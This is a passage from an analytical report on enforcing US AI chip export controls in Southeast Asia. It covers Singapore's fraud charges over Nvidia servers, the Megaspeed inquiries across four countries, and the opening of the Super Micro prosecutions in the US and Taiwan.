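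Investigators can recover weapon parts from wreckage, but the AI servers in the export cases may stay in a locked data centre for as long as they are in use, and the owner has no reason to let an investigator in. Without a photograph of the machine, investigators may have nothing to attach to a trace request. The nearest equivalent to wreckage is a server that customs officers seize in transit or that a technician photographs.

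Once somebody has read the label, though, tracing a server should be much easier than tracing a chip from a missile, because a serial number identifies one machine, while a lot number can cover thousands of identical parts sold to several customers. The servers are also expensive and new, so the maker probably still has the invoice naming the first buyer. Beyond that buyer, investigators face the same difficulty CAR had with the Chinese wholesalers.

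Customs codes are less helpful for tracing AI chips. The 50 codes on the high priority list include 8471.50, which covers processing units, and BIS notes that some goods under the 50 codes fall in 3A090, the control category for advanced AI chips. But 8471.50 also covers ordinary computers. A sudden rise in machine tools going to Kyrgyzstan is suspicious, whereas a rise in computers going to Malaysia may just mean that someone is building a data centre. O'Sullivan's argument that the trade is worth little to the country involved would not apply to Malaysia either.

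Investigators could also look for servers by their electricity use. A server with eight advanced AI chips can draw 10 kilowatts or more, so a thousand of them can draw 10 megawatts or more before cooling. A site that size needs a substantial grid connection, which the local utility will know about. Investigators could compare the power supplied with the number of servers the owner claims to have. The comparison would not identify the chips or their buyers, and it would probably miss a few dozen servers in a large commercial data centre.

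## Singapore's fraud charges over Nvidia servers

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to American server makers about who would use the servers they were buying. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. All the charges are still allegations. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips that the United States restricts, but Singapore does not enforce the American rules, so the main charge is fraud.

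### An anonymous tip and three arrests

The case began with an anonymous tip that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going from Singapore to Malaysia, and perhaps on to another country. Investigators found possible breaches of Singapore law and carried out raids on 26 February 2025. According to Malay Mail (2025), they arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them the next day.

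Two of the three, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were executives of the Aperia group of technology companies. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025) describes the early charges. Wei and Woon allegedly told Dell and Super Micro, two American server makers, that the servers would go only to authorised end users. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. In March prosecutors put the amounts involved at about US$250 million for Wei and Woon and US$140 million for Li.

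At a press conference on 3 March, K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said that the tip did not come from any government and that the United States had made no request in the matter (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025). Nobody can check who sent an anonymous tip, but American officials could easily have contradicted his statement about the United States if it was false.

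In January, American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter that called for strict licensing for countries unwilling to stop shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). This pressure probably gave the government a reason to act quickly and explain itself in public.

### What Singapore asked for

Shanmugam told reporters that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". He said it had asked the United States for information and documents, because the suppliers were linked to that country, and had asked Malaysia whether the servers had stayed there or gone elsewhere. Singapore needed this information from both countries to investigate and possibly to prosecute, he said. He added that Singapore had told the United States it would support any American investigation if the servers turned out to contain controlled items.

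In most of the earlier cases, the country that wanted to restrict the goods asked another country to investigate. Singapore, in the middle of the route, opened its own case and then asked the governments at either end for evidence. It could therefore tell them which suppliers, companies and offence it was asking about.

Shanmugam did not say which channel Singapore used. He based the request on good relations between law enforcement agencies, which suggests it began with police or customs contacts.

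At a hearing on 27 June, nearly four months after the press conference, a prosecutor said that police had asked local and foreign agencies for evidence and were still waiting for some replies. Reuters reporter Yong also wrote that the prosecution needed time to seek responses from overseas parties. Part of the delay was domestic, since the police had examined only 35 of the 53 electronic devices in the case.

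The prosecutor said the missing evidence could materially affect the charges. Li's lawyers had already questioned the delay in May, when prosecutors asked for 12 weeks and the judge gave them eight (Alkhatib, 2025, *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*). In August, prosecutors asked for another eight weeks, citing investigations of a "significant scale" (Alkhatib, 2025, *Nvidia chips probe*). If a foreign agency takes six months to answer, a prosecutor may have to justify several adjournments to a judge in that time.

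Malaysia may also have had little evidence to share. Its permit rule for American AI chips dates only from July 2025, so if the servers left before then, officials would have had to look for them in ordinary customs records. Police statements on the case in April and July 2026 do not mention evidence from either country.

### The company on the EU's list

At the same press conference, a Financial Times reporter asked whether Singapore had taken any action against a local company that the EU had sanctioned the week before. Shanmugam said that his job was policing and fraud, and that the trade ministry was better placed to answer.

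*EU sanctions second S'pore firm over alleged links to Russia's military efforts* (Wong, 2025) identifies the company as Splendent Technologies, an electronics distributor. The EU accused it and dozens of other firms of supporting Russia's military with dual-use goods. Splendent's website said it had suspended business with Russia. Wong went to the address on the website and found another company, where an employee had never heard of Splendent. The registered address belonged to a firm that provides services to other companies, and a director there had never met any of Splendent's staff.

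One brief answer is weak evidence of how Singapore treats foreign listings, and the trade ministry may well have looked into the company. But the answer is consistent with the law, since an EU listing has no legal force in Singapore. The EU's published accusation was also too general to identify a particular false statement that the police could investigate. The anonymous tip was apparently more useful because it concerned actual shipments, which the police could check against documents in Singapore.

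### Fraud instead of an export offence

Eight days before the raids, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. He added that companies should take those controls into account where they apply, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025). Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued that April with the trade ministry, says that Singapore's own controls follow the main multilateral groups and UN sanctions, and warns that Singapore will use its own laws against companies that evade foreign controls through fraud or dishonesty.

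The main charge is under section 424B of the Penal Code, which criminalises "fraudulently or dishonestly" making a false representation in connection with a contract for goods or services. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The section came into force on 28 July 2023. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023), the government wanted it to cover complicated schemes with no obvious victim, such as the rigging of the London interest rate Libor.

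Prosecutors do not have to prove that the false statement deceived anyone or, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023), that it was material, meaning important to the deal. It is therefore no defence that the supplier would have sold the servers anyway. The earliest alleged false statements date from November 2023, less than four months after the section took effect. For a sale before the section took effect, prosecutors might have had to charge cheating and prove that the supplier was deceived.

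The law, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, also defines a false representation broadly. The statement must be untrue or misleading, and the person making it must know that it is, or might be. It can concern someone's state of mind, so a buyer makes a false representation if he says he intends to keep a server but has already agreed to sell it. A form that a buyer submits to an automated ordering system also counts, even if no human reads it.

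The section therefore covers a trader who lies to the seller, even if he tells customs the truth about the next destination. In his press conference, Shanmugam described possible false declarations to Singapore's agencies, including customs documents. He also warned that his information was preliminary and that the charges might change. The fraud charges that the police have described since then all concern statements to suppliers.

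### More defendants and a restrained house

Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, became the fourth defendant on 2 April 2026. The Singapore Police Force said in *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) that it had been investigating 22 individuals and companies. It accused Lim of conspiring with Wei and Woon to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers.

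Singapore charged four companies in July and brought additional charges against four people. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) alleges that, between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim made false statements of this kind to Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus. Each of the three now faces eight fraud charges. Three Aperia companies face eight between them, and Luxuriate Your Life faces two. Li faces two fraud charges and three others, including one for running a business for a fraudulent purpose. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three suppliers of wrongdoing.

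Lim and Woon also each face one money laundering charge, and Wei faces three. The largest concerns a house worth about S$55 million, which Wei allegedly bought with about S$38 million of criminal proceeds. The police have barred anyone from selling the house and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that Wei and the Aperia companies will contest all the charges. Their lawyers said that the deals had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux".

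On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions when they had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global Financial faces 35. Shi, who held senior posts at both, faces 41 charges of consenting to their money laundering offences, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Each of Shi's charges carries up to ten years in prison.

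Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, a Bulgarian report based partly on CNA's, says the servers were worth more than US$100 million in total. If the total was close to US$100 million, each of the 917 servers cost about US$109,000. A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips usually costs much more, so many of these were probably cheaper models. Singapore has not claimed that all of them contained Nvidia chips. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

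These charges extend the method to companies that bought from Aperia and are not accused of lying to a supplier. If Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, the servers are criminal proceeds, and a buyer with good reason to suspect this commits an offence by acquiring them. But the laundering charges depend on proof of the fraud, so if the court decides that Aperia's statements were honest, the case against Shi and his companies should fail too.

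### What prosecutors must prove

Some of the evidence is on devices and in bank records in Singapore. The rest may be in the United States, Taiwan, Malaysia or wherever the servers went next.

| What prosecutors must prove | Useful records | Where they probably are |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant made the statement, or conspired with someone who did | End-user statements, order forms and emails | Devices in Singapore; suppliers' files in Singapore, the United States and Taiwan |
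| The statement was untrue or misleading | Resale invoices, payments, delivery papers and serial numbers | Singapore for resales there; Malaysia or beyond for the servers' later movements |
| The defendant knew that it was, or might be, untrue | Messages with other buyers, and orders that predate the statement | Devices in Singapore; buyers' files, perhaps abroad |
| The defendant acted fraudulently or dishonestly | Internal discussions, payments and conversations with suppliers' staff | Singapore and the suppliers' offices |

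According to LawPlayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 24*, a copy of the statute, an act is dishonest if the defendant intends a wrongful gain or loss, or knows that reasonable and honest people would call the act dishonest. A genuine mistake about the contract is not an offence.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that a server contained a restricted chip, that anyone needed an American licence or that the servers reached China. Proving that they reached China would be difficult, since neither Singapore's investigation nor Malaysia's has found that they did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

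How much foreign evidence prosecutors need depends on what the defendant said. The police now allege that Aperia's executives named an Aperia company as the end user. If that company sold the servers to Superphi or NJ Global Financial, the sales records could show that it was not the end user, wherever the servers went afterwards. Prosecutors would still have to match the servers in those 41 transactions to the ones covered by the false statements, probably by comparing serial numbers with the suppliers' records. They would also have to show that Aperia did not change its plans after buying the servers, and an order from Superphi that predated the end-user statement would be very strong evidence of that.

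The case against Li may depend more on foreign records. He allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. Evidence that somebody else was using the servers would fit that statement, so prosecutors may need to find out whether the company sold or leased them. Li also allegedly claimed to be an employee of the company when he controlled it. That claim should be easier to disprove with documents and witnesses in Singapore.

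### A charge that needs no agreement with Washington

The main advantage of a fraud charge is that it doesn't require Singapore to endorse the American controls. China, an important trading partner, objects to those controls but would find it harder to object to punishing someone for lying to a supplier. Prosecutors in Taiwan have also used an ordinary offence, forgery, in a server case.

Dual criminality should rarely be an obstacle either. The offence also depends on the false statement, not on where the goods went. Tan See Leng told parliament that most of the Nvidia revenue billed to companies in Singapore involved no physical shipment into the country. Singapore's customs service may have no useful records of such sales, but a company there could still have lied to the supplier about the end user.

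Prosecuting buyers for fraud works only if the supplier asks who the end user is. Suppliers ask largely because American law gives them a reason to, so the method still depends partly on the American controls. If a buyer openly says that it will resell the servers in Malaysia, it has not lied, and Singapore would have no fraud to prosecute. Prosecution is also harder when the supplier's question is vague. A cloud company that owns servers and rents them to a customer abroad could plausibly call itself the end user, unless the form says otherwise.

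Without foreign records, prosecutors may be unable to disprove a claim that the servers went where the buyer said. Foreign records may also matter to the defence. A defendant could argue that the supplier's staff knew about the resale and told him how to fill in the form, and the emails that could settle whether they did may be on a server in California. Under section 424B, that argument would not be a complete defence, because the offence does not require anyone to have been deceived, but it might persuade a judge that he was not dishonest.

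A fraud conviction also does not bring the servers back. Singapore could restrain the house and bank accounts because they were within its reach, but the servers had apparently left before the raids. A government that mainly wants to stop Chinese companies from using the chips would need Malaysia's help to find them while they were still in Malaysia. Singapore probably asked too late for the Aperia servers, which allegedly changed hands between May 2024 and February 2025. It has continued to seek foreign evidence, including information about Super Micro for its separate investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed.

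## The Megaspeed inquiries in four countries

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that puts Nvidia's AI hardware in Southeast Asian data centres and rents out the computing power. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Authorities in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have also looked into the company or its subsidiaries. By early December 2026 nobody had charged Megaspeed with a crime, and it denies any illegal transfers.

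The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought at least US$4.8 billion of hardware with Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Dakwaan M'sia pintas sekatan cip Nvidia ke China*. Reuters later reported that Megaspeed had recorded contracts worth US$13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware subject to US restrictions on exports to China, according to The Business Times' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*. The larger figure may include undelivered orders.

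Megaspeed's customers reportedly include Chinese companies such as Alibaba. American rules largely allowed such companies to rent chips in Malaysia until November 2026, so finding Chinese customers there would not have shown that any chips had gone to China.

Governments said little about their inquiries until that month, when news reports about Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, drew attention to the company. Some American officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but this is unproven and Beijing denies it. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) on 12 November. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) followed four days later. The table combines these accounts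 with what Malaysian ministers and an Indonesian official told reporters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs start their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed |
| March 2025 | Singapore asks the United States and Malaysia for information about servers |
| April 2025 | Malaysian police start investigating American allegations about chips passing through Malaysia |
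| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS visits Megaspeed on 24 June |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asks American officials for help with Super Micro |
| 14 July 2025 | Malaysia announces permits for exports of American AI chips |
| From September 2025 | Singapore repeats its request to the Justice Department and the FBI |
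| February 2026 | Singapore finds insufficient evidence against Huang, who leaves the country |
| 2026, before November | Indonesian police reportedly search Megaspeed's local subsidiary for the FBI |
| 23 November 2026 | The United States puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

### Nvidia knew before Singapore did

Singapore and the United States investigated Megaspeed separately for about four months in early 2025. Singapore, where Megaspeed had its headquarters, says it first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June, when BIS carried out a post-shipment verification there. The US Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its sales records the month before. If both accounts are accurate, the Americans told Nvidia before they told the Singapore police.

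They may have had good reasons. Nvidia had the records, and an inquiry is easier to keep secret if few foreign officials know about it. But in March, when its police were already looking into Megaspeed, Singapore had publicly asked Washington for information about servers. Neither government has said whether that request named the company. If it did, somebody in Washington should have noticed that both countries were investigating the same firm.

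The two governments also describe the June visit differently. The American departments call it an "enforcement action" that BIS agents carried out with Singapore's law enforcement officials, and say the agents interviewed Huang. Singapore calls it a voluntary check by BIS, and says its own police interviewed Huang the same day for their separate case.

Singapore is probably right that the check was voluntary, because BIS has no police powers there. But there must have been some coordination, because Singapore's police interviewed Huang and impounded her passport on the day foreign officials visited her company. The police presumably had some notice, and Singapore may have learned of the American interest while BIS was arranging the visit.

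Neither government has published what the check found. According to the ministry, the servers in Singapore's inquiry had passed through the city to Malaysia without entering the local market. If BIS officers visited only Megaspeed's Singapore office, they could have read documents and questioned Huang, but they probably saw few of the chips.

### Singapore's requests about Super Micro

Singapore's police also wanted information about Super Micro, one of the server makers in the Aperia fraud case, and found the company's cooperation limited. At a meeting on 7 July 2025, police and prosecutors asked American authorities for help, and they have repeated the request several times since September 2025. By November 2026, Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

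Super Micro disputes this. According to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*, the company said it had voluntarily provided information and engaged with all of Singapore's requests, and had fully cooperated with American and Taiwanese officials. If the newspaper paraphrased closely, Super Micro claimed less cooperation with Singapore than with the United States and Taiwan. A company can engage with a request without fully meeting it, so both sides may be describing the same replies.

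Super Micro also denies that Megaspeed has ever been its customer. On 1 December it added that Megaspeed had never been an end user of its products, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Singapore has said only that companies under investigation bought the servers, without naming Megaspeed, so the first denial does not contradict its account. Singapore's prosecutors allege that other companies in the inquiry lied to Super Micro to get servers.

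Super Micro can be less sure of the second denial, because a manufacturer normally knows only the end user that its buyer declared. When police suspect that buyers lied about the end user, they cannot learn much from the absence of a name in the supplier's files.

American officials have not explained why Singapore received so little. The FBI did not respond to questions from The Straits Times, and the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of charges against Super Micro's co-founder, according to the newspaper's article *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. That case may be part of the explanation, because prosecutors preparing it had reason to keep another country's police away from the same records and witnesses, and grand jury secrecy may have covered some of the documents. But this explanation became weaker once the charges were public,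 and Singapore was still complaining eight months later.

Singapore may also have used the wrong channel. The ministry describes a meeting and repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI, but does not mention a formal request for mutual legal assistance. Such a request is fairly easy to justify for business records, and an American court could have compelled Super Micro to produce them. If Singapore never sent one, it relied on American officials to persuade Super Micro to hand over the records while they were investigating the company themselves. Sixteen months is a long time to wait for sales records if it did send one.

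Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, later discussed the Megaspeed dispute with Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. They agreed to keep talking but did not disclose any next steps.

### Alice Huang leaves Singapore

In February 2026 Singapore's police, in consultation with the Attorney-General's Chambers, concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations about servers. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day. Singapore has barred her from coming back.

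The conclusion does not mean that the declarations were true. Police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had left Malaysia, which would contradict what companies had declared in Singapore. Police had received little American help with Super Micro when they decided about Huang, and Singapore has not said whether Malaysia sent anything useful. Better records might have cleared her, or shown that the declarations were false without showing that she knew.

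The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began, so police there will need another government's help to question anyone who does not come voluntarily.

The United States may also have missed a chance to question Huang again in Singapore. She had no passport for eight months, and for at least part of that time the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of the company she had run. Neither government has mentioned a later American request to question her. Singapore could not have kept her there indefinitely without charging her, but an interview would have been far easier to arrange then than it is now. She is a Hong Kong resident, and reporters have been unable to reach her.

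### Empty racks in Indonesia

Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in 2026 because the FBI wanted to trace Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had bought, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips. The newspaper's source, a senior government official who spoke anonymously, said most of the hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. A senior police officer declined to comment.

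Nobody has publicly confirmed this account, and it is hard to reconcile with Singapore's, in which the servers went to Malaysia. They could have continued to Indonesia, but no government has published evidence that they did.

The private jet is unlikely to have carried "much" of the hardware. A server with eight of Nvidia's leading chips weighs about 130 kilograms and costs several hundred thousand dollars. Half of US$4.8 billion would buy roughly 6,000 to 8,000 of these servers, weighing 800 to 1,000 tonnes in total. A private jet can carry a few tonnes at most, so moving them would take hundreds of flights. Smugglers could reduce the weight by shipping only the boards that hold the chips, but a ship or a cargo plane would still be a more obvious choice.

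Nobody appears to have installed chips in the racks, but this proves little because a company waiting for a delivery would also have empty racks. Megaspeed's subsidiary works from another company's office in South Jakarta and rents data centre space on an industrial estate outside the city, and it is unclear which of these the police searched. The location matters because empty racks would be suspicious in a data centre that should have been running for a year, but packed racks in an office would not be.

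Even so, if the official is right, the FBI got what it asked for in Indonesia. The United States and Indonesia apparently have no legal assistance treaty, but Indonesian police still searched a specific company's premises for a specific product. That request was easier to carry out than Singapore's, which was to get an American company to share more information.

### Had anyone asked Malaysia?

On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. But Singapore said in March 2025 that it had asked Malaysia for information for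 its server inquiry.

An informal request would explain most of the difference. Singapore said it had approached Malaysia's law enforcement agencies on the basis of good relations. The next day Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said that police and customs were investigating and that Malaysia was in contact with its Singaporean counterparts, according to CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*. Malaysia clearly knew that Singapore was interested. But a request under the regional legal assistance treaty, unlike a call between police forces, would have gone to Malaysia's central authority and left a record that the prime minister's staff could find.

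The American allegations seem to have reached Malaysia informally too. On 14 November the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said police had been investigating since April 2025 whether people were using Malaysia to get around American chip controls. He said the allegations had come through the trade ministry, which leads the inquiry and passes the police's findings to the US authorities, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* and its Malay-language report.

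So Johari's own ministry was leading an inquiry into American allegations and reporting back on it. His statement could still be accurate if the United States had only sent leads and never formally requested evidence. The earlier approaches may also have concerned other companies. Singapore's request was about the servers in its fraud case, and Saifuddin did not say whether the police were investigating Speedmatrix.

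Neither explanation accounts for how little Malaysia seemed to know. On 13 November 2026 the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether imported chips had left the country. Singapore had asked much the same question about its servers 20 months earlier, and Malaysian customs officers can check their own records without a formal foreign request. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would review re-exports itself under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

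### Permits to leave but not to enter

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a trade ministry permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country, but not to import them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

The rule helps governments that want Malaysia to investigate. Malaysia says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but re-exporting the chips without a permit now breaks its own law, so dual criminality should be less of an obstacle. The rule probably does not help with chips that left before it took effect, and Speedmatrix reportedly started buying in June 2024.

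The lack of an import permit makes violations hard to detect. Suppose a company brings in 1,000 servers and secretly sends 400 to China. It does not apply for an export permit, so the ministry's permit files contain no record of the shipment. An official who visits the company's data centre counts 600 servers and sees nothing wrong. If the ministry had issued an import permit for 1,000, the official would know that 400 were missing.

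Without that figure, officials have to work out the total from loosely coded customs declarations or from the supplier's sales records, which are usually abroad. Data centres do not have to disclose their end users either. Speedmatrix rents space and brings its own servers, so the building's owner may not know exactly what is in the racks.

Malaysia may soon close part of this gap. Its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the example, the 600 remaining servers would draw only about 60 per cent of the power that 1,000 would. A company could say that it had switched some servers off, but an inspector could then ask to see them.

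### The American case moves to the Justice Department

The American departments say the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check, and they present this as a normal next step. The New York Times, as summarised by NDTV Profit, reported that the transfer was unusual and followed an approach by Nvidia.

In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce investigators to ask about the Megaspeed case. He reportedly wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised him to contact them. They declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to continue and follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. But some officials worried that the department's dealings with Nvidia could compromise the investigation. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and hand over the case.

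There is no evidence that Kessler told anyone to share information or change a finding, or that the email caused the transfer. Criminal charges have to come from Justice Department lawyers, so they would have become involved eventually. It is less common for them to ask Commerce to stop, because Commerce could have restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology while prosecutors worked on the criminal case.

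The transfer may also have made cooperation with Singapore harder. Singapore's police had dealt with BIS in June, but from September they sent their requests about Super Micro to the Justice Department and the FBI. Those agencies had to protect a possible trial, and they hadn't made the June visit.

By December the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro's products. The department regards Nvidia as a witness, according to people familiar with the matter, and the investigations could still end without charges.

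### Seventeen months before the listing

Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the check. The government has not publicly explained the delay. MeriTalk reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote on 15 November that the department had put off restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Republican senator Pete Ricketts also criticised it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case.

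The Justice Department's request to suspend work on the case may explain part of the delay. Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to hold off to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the American interest since June 2025. Commerce had also not added any company to the list since October 2025, so the delay may have been unrelated to Megaspeed.

The delay probably mattered. The Business Times reported that trade records show a shipment of Nvidia circuit boards for AI chips arrived for Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The boards may have come through another supplier or from an older order. A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it, while an Entity List entry for Speedmatrix would have required anyone shipping the boards to get an American licence.

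American officials now review licence applications for the seven companies with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that this will have almost no effect on Nvidia chips, because most are made in Taiwan. Commerce did not give Megaspeed a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends American control to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

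Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees with McGuire, noting that a separate American rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the chips in this case, so the listing should have a real effect on them. McGuire's point is stronger for less powerful chips that the rule does not cover.

The seven companies include Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The listings don't prove that any of the seven diverted restricted chips.

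### Megaspeed's own count

Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and complies with American export controls. In December 2025 it said inspections and reviews by American authorities, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal chip transfers. The American departments have not published a finding. Malaysia's trade ministry now says it never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to data centres were part of routine monitoring.

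On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed's chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

A count like this could resolve much of the uncertainty, because Megaspeed can enter its own server rooms without anyone's permission. The lawyers would need to record every server's serial number and location and compare them with the suppliers' records of what Megaspeed and its subsidiaries bought. A total alone would be almost useless, since nobody outside the company knows how many chips it should have.

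The law firm works for Megaspeed, so investigators will also want to check a sample of the servers themselves. Lawyers can still report findings that damage their client, as the American firm Toshiba hired in 1987 did when it reported that employees had burned records. If Megaspeed gives the four governments the full list, each can compare it with its own records, but they will learn very little if the company publishes only a conclusion.

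### Licences for five countries

Under the American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, licence files for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will show BIS who said they would receive future shipments of advanced AI chips, and where. Malaysia lacks roughly this information because it has no import permit, but American confidentiality law will limit how freely BIS can share the files.

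The rule also covers renting chips to Chinese companies. Suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give companies based in China more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Megaspeed's chip rentals to Chinese customers could therefore need American approval even if every chip stays in Malaysia.

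When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. These criteria are more useful than the rule's general threat against countries that "tolerate evasion", because a government that lets officers inspect a data centre can expect its cooperation to help local companies get chips.

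But the rule does not commit the United States to cooperate in return. Singapore could be judged on its cooperation with BIS while still waiting for the Justice Department and the FBI to help with Super Micro. Malaysia has said it will carry out its own checks under its own law, and will probably want to see the American evidence about Speedmatrix before taking the company to court.

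## The Super Micro prosecutions in the United States and Taiwan

By November 2026, prosecutors in New York and in the Taiwanese port of Keelung had charged people who worked for Super Micro over servers that allegedly went to China, while Singapore was still seeking the company's records. The American charges are mainly about exporting without a licence, and the Taiwanese charges are forgery and breach of trust. Neither office has charged Super Micro itself. One defendant in the American case has pleaded guilty, but the other allegations are unproven.

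### The customer in Southeast Asia

On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the men had executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

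Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips* (Gerut, 2026), it was only Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal year 2024, bringing in $99.7 million. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The timing fits a text that Liaw allegedly sent a Company-1 executive in January 2025, after the American government announced new export restrictions: "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

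Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the company is based in Bangkok and plays a key part in Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers. Alibaba denies receiving the hardware.

### Evidence in California, Taiwan and a rented warehouse

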